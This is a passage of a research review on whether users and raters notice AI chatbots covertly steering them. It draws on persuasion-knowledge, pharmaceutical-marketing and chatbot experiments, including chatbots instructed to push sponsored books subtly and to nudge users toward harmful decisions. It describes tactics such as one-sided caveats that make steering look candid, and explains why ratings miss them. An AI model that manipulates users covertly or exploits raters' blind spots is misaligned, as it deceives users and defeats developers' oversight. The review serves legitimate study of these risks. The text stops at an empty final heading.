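People can recognize flattery as a sales tactic and still like it. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010) describes an experiment with a department store leaflet that complimented readers on their fashion sense. Participants overwhelmingly recognized the compliments as a sales tactic, according to Scientific American. But those who had only five seconds for each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably than those who could take their time. The quick, favourable reaction also lasted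 longer. If people react to assistants in the same way, a thumbs-up clicked straight after a flattering answer would record the favourable impression, while a survey that gave users time to reflect would pick up more of their doubt.

### How much a label helps

Advertisers can also hide persuasion through native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the articles or posts around it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) notes that consumers often don't realize such content is advertising. Disclosures such as "#spon" on a social media post are meant to tell them.

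Eisend and colleagues combined 57 data sets from 61 papers, with 278,791 respondents. Each data set compared people who saw a disclosure with people who didn't. The results are correlations (r) between seeing a disclosure and the response. If the two groups are the same size, an r of 0.1 corresponds to a difference between them of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and 0.25 to about half of one.

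| Response to a disclosure | Average r |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | +0.26 |
| Understanding that it aims to persuade | +0.26 |
| Resistance, such as skepticism or feeling deceived | +0.11 |
| Credibility of the message or its source | −0.13 |
| Attitude towards the brand | −0.11 |
| Intention to buy, or otherwise favour the brand | −0.02 (not significant) |

Labels clearly help people notice advertisements, but their effect on credibility is about half as large, and their effect on people's intentions is close to zero. Jones and colleagues similarly found that students followed an AI adviser's wrong advice despite some suspicion. The correlations measure how much a label raises recognition, not what share of readers recognize an advertisement without one, so they don't give a value for p.

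Recognizing an advertisement is different from understanding its purpose. Eisend and colleagues fitted a path model, which estimates several linked effects together. In the model, recognition made people more likely to remember the brand but had almost no effect on how much they liked it (−0.02), while understanding the persuasive intent lowered their liking considerably (−0.33). The model is based on correlations between responses, so it assumes the order of cause and effect and can't prove it. The result is consistent with Campbell and Kirmani's experiments, in which thoughts about motives aroused suspicion but thoughts about tactics in general did not. Users who notice that an assistant is being charming may have no reason to lower their rating until they also consider what the charm is meant to achieve.

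Disclosures that stated the persuasive intent had a stronger effect on understanding (r = 0.45) than those that didn't (0.20). Disclosures shown after the content reduced credibility (−0.42), while those shown at other times had almost no effect on it (−0.01), though only 15 of the 82 results came from disclosures shown afterwards. Disclosure raised recognition among adults (0.30) but had almost no effect on it among children and adolescents (0.02), so ratings from young users may be an especially poor check on steering.

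Eisend and Tarrahi (2022), in *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, analysed 162 data sets from 140 papers and found that persuasion knowledge rises with advertising spending up to a point and then falls. This pattern comes from comparing separate studies, so something other than spending may explain part of it. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that users will learn to recognize when AI assistants are steering them simply because it happens more often.

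### When noticing raises trust

Most of this research treats persuasion knowledge as a source of doubt. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a broader meta-analysis, finds that persuasion knowledge usually leads to more coping and less favourable judgments of marketers, though results vary considerably between studies.

Part of the variation may depend on whether the tactic is credible. Isaac and Grayson (2017), in *Beyond Skepticism*, showed across four studies that thinking about persuasion can make a seller more credible. When the seller used a credible tactic, people who drew on their persuasion knowledge judged both the seller and the offer more favourably. For instance, a shopper might reason that a shop offering full refunds would lose money by selling bad shoes. Eisend and colleagues found tentative evidence of a similar pattern. Disclosures that used the word "advertising"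 didn't reduce credibility (r = 0.01), while other disclosures did (−0.15), though only six results involved that word.

This is the more hopeful case for trust ratings. A user who wonders why an assistant is so friendly, and then sees it recommend the cheaper product or admit that it doesn't know, has a good reason to rate it higher. If warmth made users think about motives, it would then widen the gap in ratings between honest models and models that steer users. But Isaac and Grayson's result requires that people can tell a credible tactic from a doubtful one, which is easier with a refund policy than with a confident paragraph about mortgage rates.

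### Students, scenarios and self-reports

Williams and colleagues ran all four of their experiments in class on undergraduate marketing students, who presumably know more about persuasion than most people. If even they missed the influence of a survey question, the general public probably does too. Their suspicion of the dental manufacturers may be less typical. Eisend and colleagues found no significant difference between student and non-student samples in how people respond to disclosures. But disclosure lowered credibility by an average of 0.19 among students and 0.07 among others, so a real difference can't be ruled out.

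Written scenarios may make people look more discerning than they are. Main ran one of her flattery studies as a scenario before going into the field. Participants who imagined a compliment before the purchase allowed for the clerk's motive about as much as they should have, and only those who imagined it afterwards were too suspicious. At a real counter, shoppers distinguished even less between compliments given before and after the purchase. People reading about a clerk have time to think about the clerk, which a busy customer lacks. The same doubt applies to chatbot studies in which participants read a finished conversation and say how much they would trust the assistant.

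A direct question such as "Was the author trying to persuade you?" can also put the idea into people's heads, so their answers may overstate how much they noticed on their own. The word-timing task and the secretly recorded snacks avoided this problem, but surveys of trust in AI usually rely on direct questions.

The field has mostly studied brief encounters. Buvár (2021), in *Reklám és meggyőzési tudatosság*, reviewed work published between 2015 and 2020 and found that the vast majority were experiments on what activates persuasion knowledge in a particular situation. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, think the research covers traditional media advertising well but offers too little theory to explain its effects. They suggest drawing on theories that distinguish fast from deliberate thinking, and extending the work to content marketing, where companies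 win customers with useful or entertaining material. An assistant that helps users well every day for months, and only occasionally steers them, differs more from a television commercial than anything these experiments tested.

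## Evidence on friendly sellers and advisers

A flattering clerk has only a few minutes with each customer, but a drug company's representative may visit the same doctor for years, and a host who sells kitchenware at home sells it to friends. These relationships are closer to rapport, the felt connection that can build up between a user and an assistant over many conversations. Rapport might make people less suspicious, so that they miss steering they would notice from a stranger. It might also lead people to go along with a friend whose motives they fully understand. A trust rating could miss the steering in either case.

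### Buying from friends

At a home party, a host invites friends to a sales demonstration and usually earns a reward that depends on what they buy. Frenzen and Davis (1990), in *Purchasing Behavior in Embedded Markets*, used these parties to study buyers who benefit from both the product and their relationship with the seller. The strength of a guest's tie to the seller and how indebted the guest felt to them both significantly affected the likelihood of a purchase.

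The host of a sales party doesn't have to deceive the guests. They know they are at a sale, and some will buy a bowl they don't need because they like the host. If asked afterwards whether they trusted the host, they would probably say yes, and they might be right to, but their answer wouldn't show whether they needed the bowl.

Grayson (2007), in *Friendship versus Business in Marketing Relationships*, surveyed 685 direct-selling agents and found evidence that the conflict between being a friend and wanting something from the relationship can undermine some of the commercial benefits of friendship. The conflict seemed more severe when friends started doing business together than when business contacts became friends. By analogy, a companion chatbot that begins recommending products may put users off more than a work assistant that gradually becomes friendlier. But Grayson surveyed sellers,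 so the data don't show how suspicious their customers were.

Sellers can feel conflicted about selling to friends. Ohio University's *When you want your friends to also be customers* (2020) describes research suggesting that sellers who identify with their company feel less of this conflict. The discomfort may stop a human seller from pushing a friend too hard. Developers would have to build a similar restraint into a chatbot.

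### Doctors and drug representatives

Drug companies cultivate friendships with doctors, who are trained to weigh evidence. They send representatives to visit doctors because doctors decide which prescription drugs patients get. *Following the Script* (Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 2007) describes how this works in the United States, drawing on conversations between Adriane Fugh-Berman, a physician who researches drug marketing, and Shahram Ahari, a former representative. Companies spent more than $4.8 billion on such visits in 2000.

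Drug representatives look around a doctor's office for family photos, a tennis racquet or a Russian novel, ask about them, and usually type what they learn into a database afterwards. Ahari, a former representative, remembers a line from training about dinners with doctors: "The physician is eating with a friend. You are eating with a client." A representative can ask a friendly doctor for prescriptions as a favour. With sceptical doctors, representatives stop using charm, bring journal articles and ask the doctor to teach them, so a doctor who distrusts charm may never see it. Experiments that use the same friendly manner with everyone don't test this adaptation, which a chatbot could also learn.

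Doctors had doubts about what representatives told them. In a survey of 2,608 practising physicians that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite, about three quarters found the information very or somewhat useful, but only 9% thought it was very accurate, while 72% called it somewhat accurate. The companies could find out whether the visits worked without relying on these opinions, because they bought data from firms that collected pharmacies' prescription records and used it to track how each doctor's prescribing changed. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant steers its users could likewise learn more from users' decisions than from their ratings.

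Two critics of the industry wrote this account, and it can't show how often friendship changed a prescription. The studies it cites on free samples, including a randomised trial with trainee doctors, are better evidence that marketing influences prescribing. But a doctor may prescribe a drug because a sample is at hand, whatever they think of the person who left it.

DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries*, compared records of company-sponsored meals with prescriptions under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. The meals had an average value below $20. Doctors who received a single meal promoting a drug prescribed it more often, relative to similar drugs, than doctors who received none. The last column below gives a rough idea of the size of the difference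 by applying each odds ratio to the drug's average share.

| Promoted drug | Average share of prescriptions for its type of drug | Odds ratio with one meal | Share this would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

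Doctors who had more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs at still higher rates. DeJong and colleagues describe this as an association, not cause and effect. Companies aim their marketing at doctors who seem receptive, and a doctor who already likes a drug may be happier to hear about it over lunch. The study adjusted for how much each doctor prescribed, their specialty and their practice setting, but not for an existing preference for the drug. It also counted prescriptions from all of 2013 but meals only from August to December, so many of the prescriptions came before the meals. If the meals did change prescribing, the data can't separate the effect of the food from that of the sales talk or the socializing.

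### Belief in one's own immunity

Doctors often think that marketing influences other doctors more than it influences them. In *Of principles and pens* (2001), 105 trainee doctors answered a confidential survey about gifts from drug companies. 61% said that promotions and contact with the industry did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other physicians were equally unaffected. Many must have been wrong about themselves or about their colleagues, but we can't determine which without data on their prescriptions, which the survey didn't include. The survey did find that principles had little effect on behaviour, since all 13 trainees who considered conference lunches inappropriate had accepted them.

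In interviews for *GPs’ perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry*, one doctor described trying to keep a "filter" against the bias in drug representatives' presentations. Chatbot users may be similarly confident that they can filter out an assistant's bias. If so, they will underreport its influence on them in surveys, and may answer more realistically when asked about its effect on other users.

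Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research in which many people accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine that their own doctor would be affected. This is some of the most direct evidence that a personal relationship lowers suspicion, but it is still weak, because patients may choose doctors they already trust and leave those they don't.

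People can learn to resist persuasion once they see that it works on them. In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish advertisements that featured real experts from those that relied on authority figures without relevant expertise. After the lesson, students found the misleading advertisements less persuasive and the legitimate ones more persuasive. The effect extended to new examples, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory. Students resisted most when the researchers showed them that a misleading advertisement had just fooled them, and less when the researchers only told them they were vulnerable.

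A lesson like this would make trust ratings more useful, because users would give lower ratings for steering without becoming suspicious of honest help. It would also be more demanding than a banner warning that an assistant may be biased, because each user would first have to be fooled.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) used jars of coins to test whether a seller who admits a motive is less dangerous than one who hides it. According to the dissertation of the same title, some of the 147 students estimated the value of six jars and earned more for accurate estimates, but saw each jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. The others acted as advisers. They examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimators suggested values.

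Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, so they and the estimators had the same interest. Others earned more when the estimates were too high. Some of the estimators these advisers worked with saw a note under the advice that explained how the adviser was paid, and the rest did not know. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
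|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

With disclosure, advisers exaggerated more than twice as much, and estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Individual estimates were further from the truth, even though the average estimate in the last column is almost perfect. People tended to underestimate the jars, and the inflated advice happened to offset this in the average. The increase in errors was statistically significant, while the fall in estimators' pay narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052).

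A second experiment replaced the jars with houses near the university, whose prices participants could judge better. Advisers whose interests matched the estimators' suggested about $204,500 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 when it was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

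In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two possible reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they may feel that the disclosure has made biased advice fair. The first reason could apply to a chatbot whose developer rewards it for completed purchases. If a disclosure made users discount its recommendations, training might favour more forceful ones. The second reason applies only to an adviser who would otherwise hold back out of guilt.

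Knowing about a motive also doesn't tell people how far to correct for it. Cain describes another experiment, in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from a person who wanted a high answer, and others read that it was random. The figure pulled their estimates towards it, and the warnings made no significant difference.

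Disclosure can even increase reliance while reducing trust. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers recommended one of two dice, each with its own set of prizes. Some advisers would receive a prize only if the other person chose the worse die. Among people advised to choose the worse die, 52% did so when the adviser's interest was hidden, and 81% did so when the adviser had to disclose it in writing. Those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. A trust rating would have correctly indicated a problem here, whereas a developer who treated reliance as a sign of trust would have concluded that disclosure made people trust the advice more.

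The pressure was weaker when people chose in private, had time to think, or learned about the conflict from a source other than the adviser. Most chatbot users already have some privacy, since they can close the window and ignore the advice without explaining why.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review other experiments, in which disclosure reduced bias when people received feedback on the advice, could punish bad advisers, or dealt with professionals whose norms put clients first. They object that these studies made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. A doctor who prefers one of two painkillers usually has a defensible reason, and may sincerely believe it. A chatbot's recommendation would often be defensible too, and a user could not easily prove it wrong.

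In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used another coin-jar experiment to study advisers who had reputations to protect. They argue that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But reputation can only keep advisers honest if clients eventually find out how good the advice was.

### When flattery arouses suspicion

The sunglasses kiosk experiment by Main, Dahl and Darke (2007) is the clearest evidence against the idea that a friendly manner makes people less wary. Shoppers rated the clerks as less trustworthy when the clerks flattered them, according to the blog Right Attitudes (2020). The researchers' explanation was that distrust can arise automatically.

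The suspicion may have come from the sales setting. Insurance Journal (2007) quotes Peter Darke as saying that consumers are inclined to mistrust salespeople's flattery before they enter a store. The timing of praise should matter more where nothing else signals a sale. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta relied on timing in their research on overheard compliments, expecting onlookers to find praise sincere only if the customer had already paid (PsyPost, *The price of envy*).

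The kind of friendliness may matter too. The kiosk clerks were strangers who used three prepared compliments on everyone they flattered. Drug representatives spend months learning what a particular doctor cares about and may hardly need to praise anyone. Remembering a detail about someone's daughter looks less like a sales tactic than a remark about sunglasses does.

The studies also differ in that the kiosk experiment measured trust, while the home-party and meal studies measured what people bought or prescribed. A doctor could have rated a representative as untrustworthy and still prescribed the drug. The findings therefore don't contradict each other, because flattery may lower trust ratings while a long relationship raises reliance.

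Bystanders may judge flattery more harshly than the person being flattered does. In *Too Naïve to Lead*, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2024) note that flattery often benefits the flatterer, and suggest that leaders who reward it risk looking naive to observers. This gives developers another reason to use outside raters.

These studies give good reason to think that relationships affect decisions, but only indirect evidence that rapport does so by making people less suspicious. None of them randomly assigned people to a friendlier seller for several weeks and then tested whether they noticed a trick.

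### How a chatbot compares with a salesperson

A general-purpose chatbot has some of a salesperson's advantages and lacks others.

| Condition | Salesperson or drug representative | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Visible motive | The job makes it obvious | Users seldom know what the developer trained or instructed the model to do |
| Timing of praise | Close to a sale | In any answer, usually with no sale in sight |
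| Personal knowledge | Notes from earlier visits | Whatever the user types, plus stored memories in some products |
| Social obligation | Gifts, favours and a person to disappoint | Users can ignore advice privately |
| Expertise of the target | Doctors can check a claim about a drug | Users often ask because they don't know the answer |

A clerk's visible motive and obvious attempt to sell put kiosk shoppers on guard. A warm chatbot's motive is hidden and it isn't obviously selling anything, so in these two respects it should arouse less suspicion than a warm clerk.

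People may comply with a friendly seller or adviser out of obligation. Guests at a home party may buy to avoid disappointing a friend, and patients may follow a doctor's advice to avoid implying that the doctor is corrupt. A chatbot earns no commission, so users have no reason to feel mean for denying it one, unless a developer makes it talk as though it did. Users who feel attached to an assistant might still find it awkward to contradict it, but we can't tell from research on human sellers how common that is.

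Comparing two advisers could help, as it does when raters compare two answers. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to conflicted advice when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. However, this seemed to work only if people saw both advisers' advice at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A standard pairwise comparison shows both answers together but doesn't identify which model has a reason to steer the rater. If the steering is subtle, the rater has little basis for choosing except which answer seems better.

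Chatbots are also much easier to study than salespeople. Researchers can have a chatbot advise thousands of people, acting friendly to half of them and neutral to the rest, while keeping every word of the advice the same. No researcher could have run that experiment with the sales representatives who visit doctors.

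## Experiments on whether users notice steering by chatbots

An experiment can measure both how many people notice that a chatbot is steering them and how highly they rate the chatbot. The formal argument depends on both figures, because steering raises ratings only when p, the chance that a user notices it, is low enough.

Researchers have run several experiments on whether users notice steering by chatbots instructed to persuade or advertise. None compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one, so they show how well people notice steering by an ordinary, polite assistant. Researchers would need to vary the chatbot's tone to test whether warmth makes steering harder to notice.

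### Advertisements inside answers

For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its answers. Microsoft had already begun showing advertisements in its Bing chatbot. The study's chatbot ran on OpenAI's models and guessed each user's interests from the conversation. In sessions of about half an hour, 179 participants used it briefly for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then answered questions about it. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and the rest saw advertisements labelled with a small "Sponsored" link below the answer.

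Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of the people who got advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant noticed that the chatbot's story mentioned Marvel, but thought this was relevant to the story. About half of the people who had the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it.

Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a judge on a standard set of test conversations, gave the advertising chatbot lower scores in every category than the same model without advertisements. But the judge and the participants saw different conversations, and with about 30 people for each combination of model and advertising, the participants' preference could be partly due to chance. The chatbot also advertised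 whenever a product was remotely relevant, so people had more chances to notice the advertising than they might if a company advertised sparingly.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

A larger experiment gives a better estimate of p. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books chose one to keep from a catalogue of 5,495. The software showed them books and secretly designated a random fifth of those as sponsored. The sponsored books therefore suited participants about as well as the others, so people unaffected by the promotion would have picked one about 20% of the time.

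Each participant used one of five systems:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first without saying so.
- **Neutral chat:** a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally.
- **Pushing chat:** a chatbot with instructions to persuade people strongly to choose sponsored books, without revealing that it was doing so.
- **Labelled chat:** a chatbot that pushed just as hard, but with a warning beforehand that it would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label on those books.
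- **Covert chat:** a chatbot with instructions to push sponsored books subtly enough that people wouldn't notice.

The researchers used five leading models as the chatbot and found no significant differences between them. After participants used the chatbot, the researchers asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy in the table is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

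| System | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Rating of overall experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 3.85 |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Pushing chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 4.16 |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 4.03 |
| Covert chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 4.08 |

People chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot as with search, unless the chatbot was told to promote them. With those instructions, it nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but fewer than a quarter of users noticed any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it was promoting, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Most people missed the steering because they didn't suspect any, like the busy customers in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments.

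Even 22.3% overstates how many people noticed the steering. In the neutral chat, 10.7% of users also reported bias, even though the model described all the books alike. If a similar share would have reported bias in any chatbot, only about one user in nine reported it because of the steering.

Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but its remaining influence was harder to detect. Users chose sponsored options 41 points more often than the 20% expected by chance in the pushing chat, and 21 points more often in the covert one. Compared with the neutral chat, the share of users who noticed bias was 11.6 points higher in the pushing chat and 3.9 points higher in the covert one. The 3.9-point difference was not statistically significant.

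### How users rated the steering

Participants rated their overall experience higher in all four chats than in search. They also rated the chats higher on satisfaction, which included ease of use and enjoyment, but this difference was statistically significant only for the neutral and pushing chats.

A developer choosing between models would need to compare the chats with each other. The neutral and pushing chats received the same average rating for overall experience, even though the pushing chat changed the choices of roughly a third of its users. With about 400 people in each group, a true difference in average ratings of more than about 0.13 points is unlikely.

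The labelled chat disclosed its steering and was almost as effective as the pushing chat, but it received the lowest average rating of the four. Its rating was 0.13 points below the pushing chat's, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.084 after correction for multiple comparisons). If the difference is real, a company that selected models by their ratings would choose steering without the label.

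We can do a rough check with the earlier formula and the values from the invented example, in which missed steering raised a rating by 0.5 points and noticed steering lowered it by 2. If we treat the 10.7% who reported bias in the neutral chat as falsely suspicious, steering raises the average rating as long as fewer than 29% of users notice it. The pushing and covert chats were both below this threshold, and the labelled chat was above it. But with these values, the pushing chat should have scored about 0.16 points higher than the neutral one, which is unlikely given the data. Either unnoticed steering raised ratings less than in the example, or noticed steering lowered them more.

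The stakes were also low. People who followed the chatbot's advice got a book that was, on average, as suitable as the others, so they had little reason to complain. After choosing, participants could take one dollar instead of their book, and about two thirds did, though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The share who kept their book didn't differ significantly between the five systems.

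The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants reconsider. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three chats that pushed, by 3 in the neutral chat, and by an insignificant 1 in search. In the pushing chat, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, while five switched the other way. The book hadn't changed, so the 26 seem to have minded how the chatbot had influenced them. Their earlier ratings couldn't reflect this objection because they came before the reveal.

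### Why the steering looked like help

In the pushing chat, the models used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for the others, and linked them to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. Demonstrably false claims were rare. The models also added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often and gave them flat, brief descriptions 42 points more often.

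Of the models' tactics, one-sided use of caveats about unsponsored books was most strongly correlated with users choosing a sponsored book. This doesn't establish that the caveats caused those choices, because the models chose their tactics in response to each user. The caveats may also help explain why so few users noticed the steering, since people tend to take apparent candour as a sign of an honest adviser. To see the bias, a user would have to compare how the chatbot described all five books.

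Chatbots also use persuasive techniques without being asked, which makes steering harder to distinguish from ordinary help. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which users asked five models for information or advice. They found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 answers, compared with 63% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit. Their list of techniques includes logical argument, which appeared in 69% of the models' answers, so most of this persuasion may be harmless.

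Encouragement appeared in 53% of answers in mental health conversations, compared with about 20% overall, and compliments were also more common. A user who treated encouragement as a sign of steering would suspect a large share of supportive answers. Language models played the users in this study, so it can't show whether real people notice these techniques.

### Article 50 and the disclosure of intent

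If users rarely notice steering, the law can require companies to disclose it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots and other AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI, but it doesn't prescribe a design for the notice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice in the week before the rule took effect.

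In their experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot argued for an assigned position with facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy. One group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both stating that they were talking to an AI. A third group also learned which position the chatbot was supposed to persuade them to accept, and that it had instructions to hide this goal. Their card quoted the instructions. The chatbot had no information about which notice each person had seen.

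| Average result | No label | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Feeling towards the chatbot (0 = very cold, 100 = very warm) | 63 | 64 | 59 |
| Agreement that it tried to manipulate them (1–7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Awareness that it was trying to persuade them (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The last three rows are statistical estimates for a person who began with a neutral attitude to the policy.

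The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion or to the ratings. Even without the label, about 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no new information. Participants who were shown the label hadn't overlooked it either, since 98% of them remembered it afterwards.

Disclosing the chatbot's intent cut the shift in attitudes by half. Participants also argued more with the chatbot in their heads and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. Their ratings of the chatbot became only modestly more negative. Even after reading its instructions, people on average felt slightly warm towards the chatbot and tended to disagree that it had tried to manipulate them. They rated their enjoyment at 64 out of 100, compared with 67 and 68 in the other groups.

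When the researchers asked afterwards, participants who saw no statement of intent leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, though the question may have suggested this. They had still moved twice as far towards its position as participants who saw the statement. A general sense that a chatbot is making a case seems to offer less protection than knowing its exact instructions, broadly as the Persuasion Knowledge Model would predict.

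Less persuasion isn't always better for the user. The chatbot argued from evidence, and some people may have dismissed sound evidence once they knew the chatbot's purpose. But persuasive claims may also be wrong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier experiments in which models were more persuasive when instructed to persuade with information. Under these instructions, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

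### Why a "Sponsored" label did less

People who used the labelled chat in the book experiment also read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and they saw which ones. Even so, sponsored choices fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%. Since 20% would be expected by chance, the label and warning removed about 14% of the steering, whereas the statement of intent in the policy experiment removed about half of the persuasion. The 14% estimate is uncertain, because the data are compatible with a fall of up to 15 percentage points, or 37% of the steering. The true difference between the two kinds of disclosure could therefore be much smaller.

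The reason may be that a "Sponsored" label describes the product, while the statement of intent described the chatbot's instructions. About 60% of people in the labelled chat said they had noticed no bias. Perhaps they saw that a book was sponsored but didn't connect this with the chatbot's enthusiasm for it. When they later learned the full purpose of the experiment, they gave up their books about as often as people who had seen no label, which suggests that this information was new to them.

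Low stakes probably matter too. Someone with an opinion on tax policy can fall back on it after discounting the chatbot's arguments, but a person choosing between unfamiliar novels has little to go on except the descriptions, and may reasonably not care whether a publisher paid for one of them. The statement of intent reduced persuasion on all 60 issues in the policy experiment, but none of those issues was much like choosing a book, so the experiment doesn't settle whether low stakes matter.

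The models in the labelled chat could also respond to the label, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. This seems to have had little effect on the result, since the researchers estimated that changes in the models' tactics accounted for almost none of the difference between the labelled and pushing chats.

Familiarity may also matter, because people see "Sponsored" labels whenever they shop online but rarely see a chatbot's secret instructions. If so, a statement of intent could lose some of its effect once people got used to it, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. Testing both kinds of disclosure on the same shopping assistant over several weeks would help separate these explanations.

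### Warnings during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM that points out, during a conversation, which answers contain steering. A notice shown beforehand can't do this. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on topics such as productivity or whether to trust companies with personal data. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

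About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. They also saw tags on replies that used a manipulative tactic, and could open a tagged reply to see the phrase highlighted and read an explanation of the tactic and its possible aim.

Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Without warnings, their belief moved 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was steering them. With warnings, it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

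People who saw no warnings rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions at 5.0 out of 7 on average, even though it had instructions to steer them towards something harmful. People who saw warnings gave an average rating of 3.5. The researchers then told everyone about the manipulation and the hidden aim, and asked them to rate the advice again.

| Average rating (1–7) | No warnings | No warnings, after learning the aim | Live warnings |
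|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was accurate | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Advice was helpful | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Advice was biased | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Plan to act on some of it | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Learning the truth afterwards brought people's ratings much closer to those of people who had seen warnings. This gives some support to Liang and colleagues' proposal to collect ratings once people know the outcome. In ordinary use, though, nobody tells users about an assistant's hidden aims at the end of the conversation.

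The warnings also relied on information that a real product wouldn't have. The chatbot planned its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface used this plan to decide what to flag. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human annotators little more often than chance. The two annotators, both researchers on the project, agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Paid raters may therefore struggle to identify steering even when looking for it.

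The 78% figure could overstate how much the warnings helped people resist. The chatbot had instructions to back off when users resisted, so people who pushed back after a warning may have faced less steering. Others may have reported a smaller change in belief because they didn't want to admit that a manipulative chatbot had influenced them. The experiment didn't include an honest chatbot with occasional false warnings, so it can't show whether the interface made people better at recognizing steering or just more suspicious.

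Even when warned, users rarely complained about being manipulated. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, 40.5% contained no resistance and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. About six times as many messages objected to the content of its advice as challenged its motives. A developer who searched conversations for accusations of manipulation would find few, even among people who had seen the evidence.

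### Trust that builds over several weeks

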